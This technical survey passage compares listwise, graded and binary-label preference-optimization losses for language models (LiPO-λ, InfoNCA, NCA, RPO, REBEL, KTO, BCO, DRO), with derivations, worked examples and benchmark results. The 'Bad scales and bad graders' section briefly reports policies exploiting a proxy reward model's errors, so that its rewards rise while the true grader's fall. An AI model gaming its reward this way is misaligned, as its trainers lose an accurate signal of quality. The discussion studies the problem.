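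Every loss used the same eight answers, and the pair losses used all the pairs, so this test is fairer than the usual comparison with DPO on a single pair. The table gives win rates in percent against the reference answers in the datasets, first according to the ranking model and then according to PaLM 2, a separate language model from Google. The hinge loss penalizes any pair in which the better answer leads by less than 1.

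| Loss | TL;DR, ranking model | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | AnthropicHH, ranking model | AnthropicHH, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, all pairs | 87.2 | 67.2 | 89.7 | 42.1 |
| DPO, all pairs | 88.5 | 67.1 | 91.1 | 44.8 |
| List likelihood | 88.3 | 67.1 | 90.6 | 43.3 |
| LiPO-λ | 90.6 | 68.3 | 92.6 | 47.9 |

The list likelihood did no better than summing the losses over pairs. LiPO-λ came first in every column of the results. However, Liu and colleagues used the ranking model both to supply the labels and to choose the best checkpoint, so PaLM 2's judgments are better evidence. LiPO-λ's win rate under PaLM 2 was 1.2 points higher than all-pairs DPO's on summaries and 3.1 points higher on conversations, and each win rate has a 95% confidence interval of about one point either way. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, the leads were 1.4 and 1.0 points.

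Human raters saw one answer from each of three methods and could pick a favourite. On summaries from the small policy, they chose LiPO-λ 40% of the time, all-pairs DPO 19% and the list likelihood 16%. On conversations, the shares were 27%, 20% and 20%. On summaries from the larger policy, they were 27%, 25% and 19%, so LiPO-λ's lead over all-pairs DPO on summaries was 2 percentage points, down from 21 with the small policy.

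To test the method on human rankings without scores, Liu and colleagues trained on 2,600 OpenAssistant prompts with three ranked answers each. With PaLM 2 as the judge, LiPO-λ had a win rate of 27.1%, compared with 25.5% for all-pairs DPO and 23.5% for the list likelihood. The test set had 155 prompts, so LiPO-λ's lead over DPO amounts to two or three prompts.

### More answers, or a better loss?

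Liu and colleagues also varied the length of the list on the summarisation task. Most of the losses did better with more than two answers per prompt, including DPO with equal weights for all pairs, but only LiPO-λ kept improving steadily as the lists grew. Training on lists with an ordinary pair loss therefore gives much of the benefit. The lambda weights add to it, and both of their parts seem to help, since fixing either the gain gaps or the discount gaps at 1 gave worse results than using the full weight.

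The RRHF experiments roughly separate the effect of adding more answers from the effect of the ranking loss. Starting from Alpaca-7B, Yuan and colleagues got an average reward of −1.31 when they trained on only the two answers that the dataset supplied for each prompt. Adding four answers from the model raised this to −1.03, a gain of 0.28. When they kept all six answers but removed the ranking loss, so that the model only imitated the best one, the reward was −1.14, which is 0.11 lower. The trained model's reward was usually close to the average reward of the best answer on each training list, so they called RRHF a best-of-n learner.

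The experiments with PRO suggest something similar. Song and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on human-ranked pairs, and then on lists of three that included an added answer from Alpaca or ChatGPT. A different reward model from the one used in training scored the results from 0 to 100.

| Training lists | DPO | RRHF | PRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 52.75 | 52.25 | 55.35 |
| With an Alpaca answer | 59.27 | 55.39 | 58.72 |
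| With a ChatGPT answer | 64.10 | 63.12 | 67.97 |

Adding ChatGPT's answer raised every method's score by 11 to 13 points, while PRO's lead over DPO in that setting was about 4. With Alpaca's answer added, DPO was slightly ahead. PRO also led on the original pairs, where its use of lists can't explain the lead. Adding answers changed the quality of the answers and the labels as well as the length of the lists, because ChatGPT's answers were better than most of the originals and a reward model re-sorted all the lists.

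The quality and variety of the answers in a list seem to matter more than how many there are. Extending the lists to five answers with more from Alpaca helped little, whereas adding more from ChatGPT kept improving results. In lists of four, including one answer from Alpaca and one from Curie, a weaker model, worked better than including two from Alpaca. Song and colleagues suggest that varied bad examples better teach the model what to avoid.

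### List methods since LiPO

The results of the clearest later comparison partly conflict with LiPO's. *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization* (2025) trained two instruction-tuned models on UltraFeedback in several rounds and tested them on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which a language model compares their answers with those of a fixed model. For Gemma 2 2B, replacing a pair loss with the list likelihood raised the benchmark's two win rates from 41.4% and 54.6% to 49.8% and 62.1%. For Mistral 7B, the same change added only 1 to 2 points, and a loss that the paper calls LambdaRank gave the best result, raising the win rates from 36.4% and 41.9% to 40.3% and 46.2%.

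This comparison doesn't replicate LiPO-λ, because the loss it tested adds up pairs without the lambda weights. It also doesn't separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the number of answers. A loss that sets one good answer against several bad ones also beat the pair loss on AlpacaEval 2, which the paper attributes to using more negative examples at each step. LiPO had controlled for the number of answers when it found no advantage for the list likelihood.

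*Listwise Direct Preference Optimization with Multi-Dimensional Preference Mixing* (2025) trains a model towards a target distribution over the whole list, so its method is related to the softmax losses for graded answers. On Llama 3.2 1B, the method averaged 46.2% over six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% for DPO. Those benchmarks mostly test knowledge and reasoning, so they don't show whether people would prefer the answers.

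Other work replaces the lambda weights with a smooth approximation to DCG divided by its highest possible value. Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024) report better results with this approach than with earlier pairwise and listwise methods in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*. *Holistic Utility Preference Learning for Listwise Alignment* (2024) builds the approximation from a differentiable sorting procedure and requires larger margins between answers that are further apart in the list. Some papers still use the original weights, including *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026), which applies them to preference training across languages.

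Several papers generalise the list likelihood. *Beyond Pairwise* (2025) shows that other models of ranked choice can replace Plackett–Luce. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) extends a wider family of divergence-based pair losses to lists. *Follow the Winners* (2026) brings the Plackett–Luce likelihood into reinforcement learning and derives the KL penalty along with it. DPO is the case with two answers. These generalisations show how the methods relate, but they don't by themselves show that lists work better than pairs when both use the same answers.

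### Ties, noise and the bottom of the list

The list likelihood needs a strict order, even if the annotator had no preference between two answers. If C and D are tied in the example and the software happens to put D ahead of C, D gets a small upward push instead of 98% of the downward push, and C gets all of the downward push. A sum over pairs can leave out tied pairs, and a lambda weight is zero when two labels are equal.

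*Mult-DPO* (2026), which was written for recommender systems but includes an extension to language models, adds up the probabilities of all the orders compatible with the ties. If A and B share the top level and C and D the bottom one, it adds the 0.119 for A then B to the 0.135 for B then A, which gives 0.254 whatever the order of C and D. The number of orders grows quickly with the number of tied answers, reaching 120 for five, so the paper also derives a simpler substitute.

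Noise does the same damage as arbitrary tie-breaking. The grades of C and D differ by only 0.1, so a small annotator error could swap them. LiPO-λ would then still push both answers down, with 52% of the push on C and 48% on D. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) addresses noise by treating each list's ranking as uncertain and training for unfavourable versions of it.

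Even when the worst answers are ranked correctly, learning their order may not help much. The choice between C and D accounts for 23% of the list loss in the example. With eight answers and an untrained policy, ordering the worst four accounts for 30% of the loss, although a good policy should rarely produce any of them. When Song and colleagues trained PRO only on the choice of the best answer, its reward fell from 58.72 to 58.11 in one setting and from 67.97 to 67.75 in the other. However, their lists had only three answers, so this removed little of the ranking.

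*STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, keeps only this first choice and leaves the other answers unranked. This suits data with one good answer and several failures. In the running example, it would push B down harder than C or D because B is A's strongest rival, even though B is graded 0.8.

A single ranking model also hides differences between annotators. If half of them rank A, B, C and the other half C, B, A, the best Plackett–Luce fit gives all three answers nearly the same score, which describes neither group. *MoPLEx* (2026) fits a mixture of Plackett–Luce models instead. Computing the scores exactly for three models and eight answers would take 24 full passes through a language model for every list at each step, so the method computes the scores of a few answers exactly and estimates the rest from them.

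## Training on graded answers

If grades are rewards on a common scale, they fix the distances between the implicit rewards, whereas a ranking fixes only their order. Training should then end at the solution of the penalised objective, which is the reference policy multiplied by exp(r/α) and rescaled, where r is the reward and α is the strength of the penalty (called β in the derivation of DPO). Chen and colleagues built two losses on this solution, InfoNCA and NCA. Other methods fit the difference between two grades, or put the grade in the prompt.

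### InfoNCA: which answer came from the ideal policy?

Imagine that someone draws one answer from the ideal policy π* and K−1 answers from the reference policy, shuffles them, and asks which one came from π*. If it was answer i, the probability of drawing this set is

π*(y_i|x) · Π_{j≠i} π_ref(y_j|x) = [ π*(y_i|x) / π_ref(y_i|x) ] · Π_j π_ref(y_j|x)

The last product is the same for every i, and all positions were equally likely beforehand, so Bayes' rule leaves only the ratios in square brackets. Each ratio equals exp(r_i/α)/Z(x) by the definition of π*, and Z(x) cancels:

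P(answer i came from π*) = exp(r_i/α) / Σ_j exp(r_j/α) = w_i

This function is called the softmax, and it turns any list of numbers into probabilities that add up to one. The policy in training makes its own guess if one puts its implicit rewards in place of r/α. InfoNCA trains the policy until the two sets of probabilities match:

L_InfoNCA = −Σ_i w_i · log[ exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j) ]

The w_i are soft labels because they divide credit among the answers instead of giving it all to one. Nobody can sample from π*, but Chen and colleagues show that one can draw all K answers from the reference policy and weight each by exp(r_i/α)/Z(x). They estimate Z(x) by the average of exp(r_j/α) over the K answers, which turns the weights into the soft labels.

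With two answers and α near zero, the better answer gets a label of 1 and the other a label of 0. The loss is then −log σ(s_w − s_l), which is the DPO loss. With more answers, the same limit gives the first term of the list likelihood, which covers the choice of the best answer from the whole list.

Here is the running example with α = 0.2. The last column is the soft label minus the policy's probability, which is how strongly the loss pushes each implicit reward up or down.

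| Answer | Grade | Soft label | Policy's probability | Push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.575 | 0.256 | +0.319 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.349 | 0.345 | +0.004 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.047 | 0.209 | −0.162 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.029 | 0.189 | −0.161 |

The loss is about 1.28. An untrained policy would have a loss of log 4 ≈ 1.39, and the lowest possible value is 0.93, because the labels don't fully determine which answer came from π*. B already has almost exactly its proper share, so A gets nearly all of the upward push. C and D each get half of the downward push, whereas the list likelihood put 98% of it on D.

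The labels depend heavily on α:

| α | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.1 | 0.726 | 0.267 | 0.005 | 0.002 |
| 0.2 | 0.575 | 0.349 | 0.047 | 0.029 |
| 1 | 0.327 | 0.296 | 0.198 | 0.179 |

An untrained policy gives each answer a probability of 0.25, so training starts by raising the probabilities of answers with labels above 0.25 and lowering the rest. B's label falls below 0.25 when α drops below about 0.09. As α approaches zero, the loss pushes B's probability down as hard as those of C and D.

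The second setting is the β inside the implicit reward, which the derivation sets to 1. With any other value, a perfect fit gives log[π/π_ref] = r/(αβ) plus a constant, so the product αβ acts as the KL penalty coefficient. With α = 0.2 and β = 0.1, a perfect fit would raise the odds of A against B by a factor of e⁵ ≈ 150, and the odds of A against D by a factor of e³⁰. This target is finite, unlike DPO's, but training will normally stop long before reaching it.

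### NCA: did this answer come from the ideal policy?

NCA asks about a single answer. Someone tosses a coin, draws an answer from π* or from π_ref accordingly, and asks which it was. The probability that it came from π* is

π*(y|x) / [ π*(y|x) + π_ref(y|x) ] = exp(r/α) / [ exp(r/α) + Z(x) ]

There is no second answer to compare with, so Z(x) stays in the formula. Chen and colleagues therefore define the policy as π_ref · exp(s), without a rescaling constant, which makes its guess σ(s) and forces s to take account of Z(x). The loss has one term for each possible source:

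L_NCA = −Σ_i [ w_i · log σ(s_i) + (1/K) · log σ(−s_i) ]

The term with w_i raises each implicit reward in proportion to its soft label, and the other term lowers all of them with equal weight. The two balance at s_i = log(K·w_i), which is 0.83, 0.33, −1.67 and −2.17 for A, B, C and D. InfoNCA sets the same target differences between answers, but only NCA also fixes their overall level. Its targets make the average of exp(s_i) over the list equal 1, so the target for the best answer is never below zero, and a fully trained policy should make that answer at least as likely as the reference does.

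Suppose that training starts from zero implicit rewards, and compare this with a later moment at which all four have somehow fallen to −1:

| Answer | InfoNCA, at 0 | NCA, at 0 | InfoNCA, at −1 | NCA, at −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.325 | +0.163 | +0.325 | +0.353 |
| B | +0.099 | +0.049 | +0.099 | +0.188 |
| C | −0.203 | −0.101 | −0.203 | −0.033 |
| D | −0.221 | −0.111 | −0.221 | −0.046 |

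At the start, both losses push answers A and B up and C and D down, in the same proportions. After all four have fallen by the same amount, InfoNCA's pushes are unchanged, because the differences between the answers are unchanged. NCA's upward pushes have more than doubled, and its downward pushes have shrunk by more than half.

In these tables each implicit reward moves independently, and A would rise under either loss. In a real model, the same weights produce all four answers, so an update that makes D less likely can also make A less likely, especially if the texts are similar. DPO and InfoNCA do not correct this as long as D falls faster than A. Chen and colleagues hypothesize that the likelihood of preferred answers falls because these losses do not constrain the overall level of the rewards. Their training curves fit this hypothesis, since the likelihood of preferred answers fell with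 DPO and rose with NCA.

NCA keeps the probability of the best answer on a list from falling, but it does the same for other good answers only if α is large enough. With α near zero, it also lowers the probability of B. NCA sets its targets relative to the list, so the best of four terrible answers gets the same target as the best of four excellent ones if the gaps between the grades are the same.

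### NCA on reasoning problems

A fall in the preferred answer's likelihood should do the most harm when that answer is correct and the alternatives are wrong. Chen and colleagues tested this with preference pairs from UltraInteract, a dataset of reasoning tasks, mixed with pairs from UltraFeedback. The pairs had no grades, so the comparison tests only NCA's control of the likelihood level. Averaged over eight reasoning, coding and mathematics benchmarks, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 24.5 before preference training, 25.5 after DPO and 35.7 after NCA. For the larger Mixtral 8×7B, the scores were 56.3, 50.1 and 57.9.

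Most of the smaller model's gain came from SVAMP and ASDiv, two sets of mathematical word problems. On the other six benchmarks, NCA's average lead over DPO was 3.7 points instead of 10.2. All runs used the same β of 0.1, so a better-tuned DPO might have hurt the larger model less. Even so, DPO cut that model's score on the HumanEval coding benchmark from 61.0 to 47.6, while NCA raised it to 62.8.

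More recent models have gained much less. *Not All Preferences Deserve Gradients* (Wu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) used NCA on 4,134 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. It compared training on all the pairs, on a random subset, and on pairs chosen by its own method, SAGE, which selects those the current model confidently gets wrong. The table gives averages over eight mathematics benchmarks.

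| Model | Before | NCA, all pairs | NCA, random subset | NCA with SAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 35.5 | 36.0 | 35.4 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 45.1 | 46.0 | 43.9 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.1 | 56.6 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.8 | 70.8 | 70.0 | 71.8 |

Training with NCA on all the pairs added between 0.5 and 1.6 points. In three of the four cases, selecting pairs instead of using them all added a further gain that was larger than the first. On the smallest model, SimPO, a pair loss without a reference policy, did slightly better than NCA on the same data (36.6). Wu and colleagues didn't include DPO, so their results can't confirm or refute NCA's advantage over it.

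### Fitting the difference between two grades

Ordinary DPO does not use the size of the gap between two answers' grades. Several losses still train on pairs but include this gap. Below, Δs is the preferred answer's implicit reward minus the other answer's, and Δr is the same difference in grades.

Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, subtract an offset from the lead:

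L_offset = −log σ( Δs − c·f(Δr) )

Here c is a positive constant and f is an increasing function. They describe the offset as a lead that the model has to reach, but the loss keeps falling after that, as DPO's does. A larger offset keeps the gradient larger for longer. The method doesn't need a grade for each answer, since it also works if annotators mark a preference as slight or strong, as Meta's did for Llama 2.

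Nvidia's reward-aware preference optimisation (RPO), which the company first used for its Nemotron-4 340B model, has a definite target instead. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, study two versions:

L_squared = ½ · ( Δs − η·Δr )²

L_KL = KL( σ(η·Δr) ‖ σ(Δs) )

The number η converts grades into implicit rewards. The KL version compares two probabilities of preferring the first answer, one calculated from the grades and one from the policy. It becomes DPO as η·Δr goes to infinity. For more than two answers, the KL version compares two softmax distributions and is equivalent to InfoNCA with η = 1/α, apart from a constant that doesn't affect training.

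REBEL, from Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, uses the squared loss in a cycle. In each round, the current policy π_t writes new answers, a reward function grades them, and the next policy minimises

L_REBEL = ( β·log[π(y|x)/π_t(y|x)] − β·log[π(y'|x)/π_t(y'|x)] − (r − r') )²

The reference in this formula is the policy from the previous round, so the effect of the grades accumulates. With β = 0.1, a perfect fit multiplies the odds of A against D by e⁶ ≈ 400 in one round. After three rounds with the same grades, the factor would be e¹⁸, or about 66 million. Gao and colleagues prove that if the regression fits well, the method can compete with any policy whose answers the training data cover well. This is a reason to draw at least one answer of each pair from the current policy.

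The next table shows how strongly each loss pushes apart the two answers in a pair when one unit of grade is worth five units of implicit reward (η = 5, and an offset of 5·Δr).

| Loss | Target lead, A over B | Target lead, A over D | Push, A over B | Push, A over D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | none | none | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DPO with an offset | none | none | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| RPO, KL | 0.5 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
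| RPO, squared | 0.5 | 3 | 0.80 | 2.70 |

All three alternatives push harder on the pair with the larger difference. The squared loss does so without limit, so one badly wrong grade can dominate an update. The KL loss's push never exceeds 1.

Amini and colleagues mostly used the logarithm of the grade difference as the offset. On a scale from 0 to 1, this gives −2.3 for A over B and −0.5 for A over D. A negative offset reduces the penalty for ranking a pair in the wrong order. Multiplying all the grades by ten changes the offsets to 0 and 1.8, so training pushes the answers in both pairs apart much more strongly. In their test on film reviews, training with the logarithm reached a reward of about 0.8 at a KL divergence of 0.4, compared with about 1 for the unscaled difference. They note that the right scaling can depend on the task.

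The experiments used models that were small even for the time. When GPT-2 Large was trained to write positive film reviews with only 5,000 preference pairs, every run that achieved the best reward for a given distance from the reference model used the offset. For Reddit summaries, people supplied the grades on a seven-point scale, and GPT-4 preferred the offset version to plain DPO in 51%, 50%, 62%, 48% and 57% of cases at five sampling temperatures. Each percentage is based on 100 prompts, so the advantage is small at best.

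### Putting the grade in the prompt

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Augmented Data Enhances Direct Preference Alignment of LLMs*, leave the loss alone and change the data. They add an instruction such as "generate responses of score 9" to the prompt and turn each pair into two. If the instruction names the grade of the better answer, that answer is the preferred one. If it names the grade of the worse answer, the preference is reversed. Writing s(y|g) for the implicit reward of an answer when the prompt requests grade g, the DPO loss for the original pair becomes

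L = −log σ( s(y_w|r_w) − s(y_l|r_w) ) − log σ( s(y_l|r_l) − s(y_w|r_l) )

When people use the trained model, the prompt always requests the highest grade. In the running example, the model learns to write A when the prompt requests 0.9 and B when it requests 0.8, so it doesn't have to unlearn B. The method also addresses a weakness of DPO that the other losses don't address. Suppose two preferred answers have grades of 9 and 1 out of 10, and both beat an answer with a grade of 0. DPO trains the model to favor both. With the grade in the prompt, the model learns to write the low-graded answer when the prompt requests a 1.

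Zhang and colleagues report better results than with plain DPO for six starting models on benchmarks judged by a language model. Their ablations suggest that doubling the number of pairs doesn't explain the whole gain. If few training answers have the top grade, the model has to extrapolate from 8s and 9s to produce a 10.

It also makes the strongest assumption about the grades:

| Method | What the grades have to mean | Change that makes no difference |
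|---|---|---|
| InfoNCA, NCA | Differences within a prompt, in units of α | Adding a constant to all grades for a prompt |
| DPO with an offset | Size of the difference in each pair | The same |
| RPO | Differences, in units of 1/η | The same |
| REBEL | Differences, in units of implicit reward | The same |
| Grade in the prompt | A fixed quality that is the same for every prompt, with a known maximum | Renaming the grades consistently everywhere |

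The losses in the first four rows discard any information in the grades about whether a prompt's answers are good or bad overall. Training on answers labelled good or bad is another way to keep that information.

### How much the grades add

Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. For plain DPO, they paired the best of the four answers to each prompt with one of the others, chosen at random. They also tried DPO on three pairs per prompt, matching the best answer with each of the others, and on all six possible pairs. GPT-4 graded the models' answers on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended questions, and people compared each model's answers with those of the plain DPO model.

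| Method | MT-Bench, out of 10 | Win rate against plain DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 6.45 | – |
| DPO, one pair | 7.34 | 50.0% |
| DPO, three pairs | 7.22 | 58.1% |
| DPO, six pairs | 7.38 | 48.1% |
| InfoNCA | 7.63 | 56.9% |
| NCA | 7.52 | 59.4% |

Human raters judged DPO on three pairs about as good as the two losses that use grades, so the additional answers may explain much of the gain. The percentages are consistent with 160 verdicts, one for each turn of 80 two-turn conversations, in which case NCA's lead over three-pair DPO would be two verdicts. The graded losses do score higher on MT-Bench, but another result from the same experiments also suggests that the number of answers matters. InfoNCA scored 7.38 with two answers per prompt, hardly better than DPO, and 7.63 with four.

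The default α in these experiments was 0.01, and UltraFeedback's grades ran from 0 to 10. If Chen and colleagues didn't rescale the grades, an answer graded half a point above another had odds of e⁵⁰ to 1 over it. If they divided the grades by ten, the odds were still about 150 to 1. At that setting, InfoNCA mostly teaches the model which of the four answers is best, and the distances between grades hardly matter.

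Sun and colleagues' experiments better isolate the value of the distances. One large reward model graded the training answers and also judged the trained models, so the grades were correct by construction. All the answers came from the starting model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 or 70 billion parameters. The table gives win rates against the starting model on prompts like those used in training.

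| Loss | Answers per prompt | 8B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 70.5% | 81.7% |
| RPO, KL | 2 | 69.1% | 78.7% |
| RPO, KL | 4 | 70.2% | 77.1% |
| RPO, squared | 2 | 63.3% | 72.1% |
| RPO, squared | 4 | 60.1% | 76.1% |
| RPO, KL, on-policy answers | 4 | 78.6% | 85.7% |

Even with perfect grades, RPO was no better than DPO when the answers were fixed in advance, and the squared version was clearly worse. Using four answers instead of two made no reliable difference, contrary to what Chen and colleagues found. Their four answers came from different models, so the longer lists probably added more variety. The larger improvement here came from sampling new answers during training.

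Gao and colleagues got better results from the squared loss. On Reddit summaries, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with REBEL beat human-written summaries 70.2% of the time, as judged by GPT-4, compared with 63.1% when they used the DPO loss in the same on-policy procedure. They also trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on the best and worst of five answers. One round of REBEL reached a length-controlled win rate (adjusted for answer length) of 48.3% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 44.9% for DPO on identical data. The unadjusted rates were almost equal, at 41.8% and 41.6%. The squared loss may work better with fresh answers, but in the on-policy runs by Sun and colleagues it still came second to the KL version, and training with it sometimes broke down.

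### Bad scales and bad graders

A loss that uses the distances between grades is affected by grading errors that a ranking would hide. The mildest of these errors occurs when a grader uses a narrow range. If the distances between A, B, C and D were a third as large, the soft labels at α = 0.2 would be 0.38, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.14, the same as for α = 0.6 with the original grades. A dataset that mixes graders who use narrow and wide ranges therefore has a different effective α for each grader, and no single setting suits them all. Rescaling each grader's grades to the same spread helps, as long as the graders saw answers of similar quality.

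One can check α before training by looking at the labels. If nearly every prompt has one label close to 1, training uses the grades only to pick a winner. If all the labels are close to 1/K, the data provide almost no signal. A reasonable α gives similar labels to answers whose grades differ by no more than the grader's noise. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, MT-Bench scores were more sensitive to β than to α, but this may not hold for data with other scales.

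Soft labels reduce the damage from noise but don't eliminate it. If A and B are equally good and the difference of 0.1 is just noise, InfoNCA still trains the model to multiply the odds of A against B by 150 at the settings above.

Systematic errors are worse, because more data don't average them out. Sun and colleagues tested this by replacing the true grader with a new reward model, trained on the true grader's preference pairs, to grade on-policy answers. The new model's rewards kept rising while the true grader's fell. With the KL loss, the win rate dropped from 78.6% to 57.3% for the 8B model and from 85.7% to 52.9% for the 70B model. DPO, trained directly on preference pairs from the true grader, had reached 70.5% and 81.7%. A policy that keeps writing new answers has more opportunities to find ones that the reward model overrates than a policy trained on fixed answers.

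Repeated training gives weaker evidence of the same problem. When the true grader was available for training and also judged the results, three rounds of on-policy RPO raised the 70B model's win rate on AlpacaEval prompts to 93.8%. Gao and colleagues trained with one reward model, evaluated with other judges, and saw little benefit after the first two rounds. REBEL's score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, fell from 34.5 after one round to 30.0 after three. Gao and colleagues suspected overfitting to the training prompts, but a policy that had learned the reward model's errors would produce the same pattern.

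## Training on answers labelled good or bad one at a time

When a user clicks thumbs-down on an answer, developers learn that the answer was bad, which a ranking wouldn't show. They don't learn which other answer would have been better, or by how much. There is often no second answer to compare, because the prompt may never come up again.

A pairwise loss compares the implicit rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, so the constant β log Z(x) cancels. A loss on a single answer has no second reward to compare against, so it needs a baseline, which is the level of implicit reward above which the policy counts as treating the answer as good. NCA also scores answers singly, but it takes its targets from the grades in a list. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), Binary Classifier Optimization (BCO) and Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO) can all work from one answer at a time, and they differ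 most in how they set the baseline.

### Kahneman–Tversky Optimization

KTO takes its name from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value uncertain outcomes. People judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, respond less to each further step away from it, and mind losses more than they enjoy gains. In experiments with gambles, the median person weighed a loss 2.25 times as heavily as an equal gain. Ethayarajh and colleagues kept the reference point and the S-shaped curve, but replaced the original power function, which is numerically unstable in training, with the logistic function. The value of an answer with implicit reward s is then

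v = λ_good · σ(s − z) if the label is good

v = λ_bad · σ(z − s) if the label is bad

L_KTO = average of (λ − v)

where λ is the weight that belongs to the answer's label.

The reference point z is β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), the average implicit reward of the answers the policy would write now. If a crude change to the model raises both the implicit reward s of a good answer and the KL divergence, z rises with s and the loss hardly improves. According to Ethayarajh and colleagues, this forces the model to learn what makes the answer good.

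Sampling from the policy at every step would be slow, so they estimate z from the batch of m examples at hand. They match each prompt with the next example's answer, and the last prompt with the first answer:

z = β · max( 0, (1/m) · Σ_i log[ π(y_{i+1}|x_i) / π_ref(y_{i+1}|x_i) ] )

If three examples have log-ratios of 0.6, −1.2 and 2.1, their average is 0.5, and with β = 0.1, z is 0.05. All the examples in the batch share this value, and training treats it as a constant. The answers are mismatched with their prompts because people often picked a prompt's real answer for being clearly good or bad, which gives it an unusually large reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that the estimate is biased. If the reference policy has already learned to imitate the same good answers, the estimate soon approaches zero, and one can set z to 0.

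The gradient raises s for a good answer and lowers it for a bad one, with strength λ · σ(s − z) · [1 − σ(s − z)]. The next table compares this strength, for a good answer with λ = 1, with the strength under BCO, which uses a logarithmic loss.

| Implicit reward minus baseline | KTO | BCO |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| −2 | 0.105 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.105 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

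KTO almost ignores an answer labelled good if the policy scores it very low. This helps when the label is wrong, but it also keeps the model from learning correctly labelled answers that are hard to learn. In that case, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest a lower β and more passes through the data.

The weights λ_good and λ_bad correct for unequal numbers of good and bad answers. Ethayarajh and colleagues generally got the best results when the total weight of the good answers was 1 to 1.5 times that of the bad ones. With 1,000 good answers, 10,000 bad ones and λ_bad set to 1, λ_good would be between 10 and 15. For tasks such as preventing toxic output, they suggest giving the bad answers more total weight than the good ones.

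### Binary Classifier Optimization

Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, start from a classifier that predicts an answer's label and uses the implicit reward as its score. For one good answer and one bad answer, its loss is −log σ(s_w) − log σ(−s_l). This is the logarithm of a product that multiplies out to

(1 + e^(−s_w)) · (1 + e^(s_l)) = 1 + e^(s_l − s_w) + e^(−s_w) + e^(s_l)

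The DPO loss is the logarithm of the sum of the first two terms on the right. The classifier's loss is therefore always larger, so lowering it also lowers an upper bound on the DPO loss. Each term in the classifier's loss involves only one answer, so the answers don't have to come in pairs.

The last two terms make up the gap between the losses. Subtracting a baseline δ from both implicit rewards changes the gap but not the DPO loss, and the gap is smallest when δ is halfway between the two rewards. For unpaired data, Jung and colleagues set δ to the midpoint between the average implicit reward of the good answers and that of the bad ones, and smooth it over time.

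The argument also assumes that the good and bad answers come from the same kinds of prompt. If a model writes well and codes badly, most thumbs-up will be on writing and most thumbs-down on code. BCO corrects for this by multiplying each bad answer's loss by P(good | x)/P(bad | x), which a small separate classifier estimates from the prompt alone. A bad answer to a coding prompt with a 20% chance of a thumbs-up gets a weight of 0.25, and a bad answer to a writing prompt with an 80% chance gets a weight of 4. This makes the two sets of prompts comparable, but it gives the least weight to bad answers on the topics that draw the most complaints.

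When people disagree about an answer and a share p of them call it good, BCO's logarithmic loss is lowest at s − δ = log[p/(1−p)], leaving aside the prompt weights. That is 0.41 for 60% and 2.20 for 90%. With equal weights and a fixed reference point, KTO keeps raising s without a stopping point, though more and more weakly, whether the majority is 60% or 90%.

### Direct Reward Optimisation

Richemond, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment*, learn a separate baseline for each prompt. They train on one scored answer at a time, and the score can be a grade or simply 1 for thumbs-up and 0 for thumbs-down. For the best policy under the penalised objective, r(x,y) = s(x,y) + β log Z(x). DRO replaces the unknown last term with V(x), the output of a second network, and trains both networks to minimise

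L_DRO = ½ · ( r(x,y) − V(x) − s(x,y) )²

Richemond and colleagues prove that the ideal policy and V(x) = β log Z(x) are the only optimum if the data cover every answer that the reference policy could give. With only one answer per prompt, the loss is also zero if V(x) equals that answer's reward and the policy hasn't moved from the reference. In practice, the method depends on V being unable to memorise the reward for every prompt, so that it predicts the usual reward for answers to similar prompts.

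*Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) introduces direct Q-function optimization, an alternative to DRO for reasoning problems. The paper points out that DRO treats an answer as a single action, so rewards for separate steps of a solution have to be combined into one total, which loses the information about which step earned which reward.

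### What the labels lose, and what they add

In the running example, suppose an annotator labels A and B good and C and D bad. The table shows how hard each loss pushes the implicit rewards of 0.2, 0.5, 0.0 and −0.1. KTO's reference point is 0.1, BCO's baseline is the midpoint, 0.15, and V is the value that best fits all four answers under the current policy.

| Answer | Label | KTO | BCO | DRO, labels as 1 and 0 | DRO, grades |
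|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good | +0.249 | +0.488 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| B | good | +0.240 | +0.413 | +0.15 | −0.15 |
| C | bad | −0.249 | −0.463 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| D | bad | −0.248 | −0.438 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The labels preserve four of the six comparisons, those that put A or B over C or D. They lose "A over B" and "C over D", along with all the distances between grades. Of the six comparisons, the policy gets only "A over B" wrong. With labels, all three losses push A up harder than B, but only because B is already further above the baseline. The label columns would stay the same if A and B swapped grades. With grades, DRO pushes B down because B's implicit reward is too high relative to A's.

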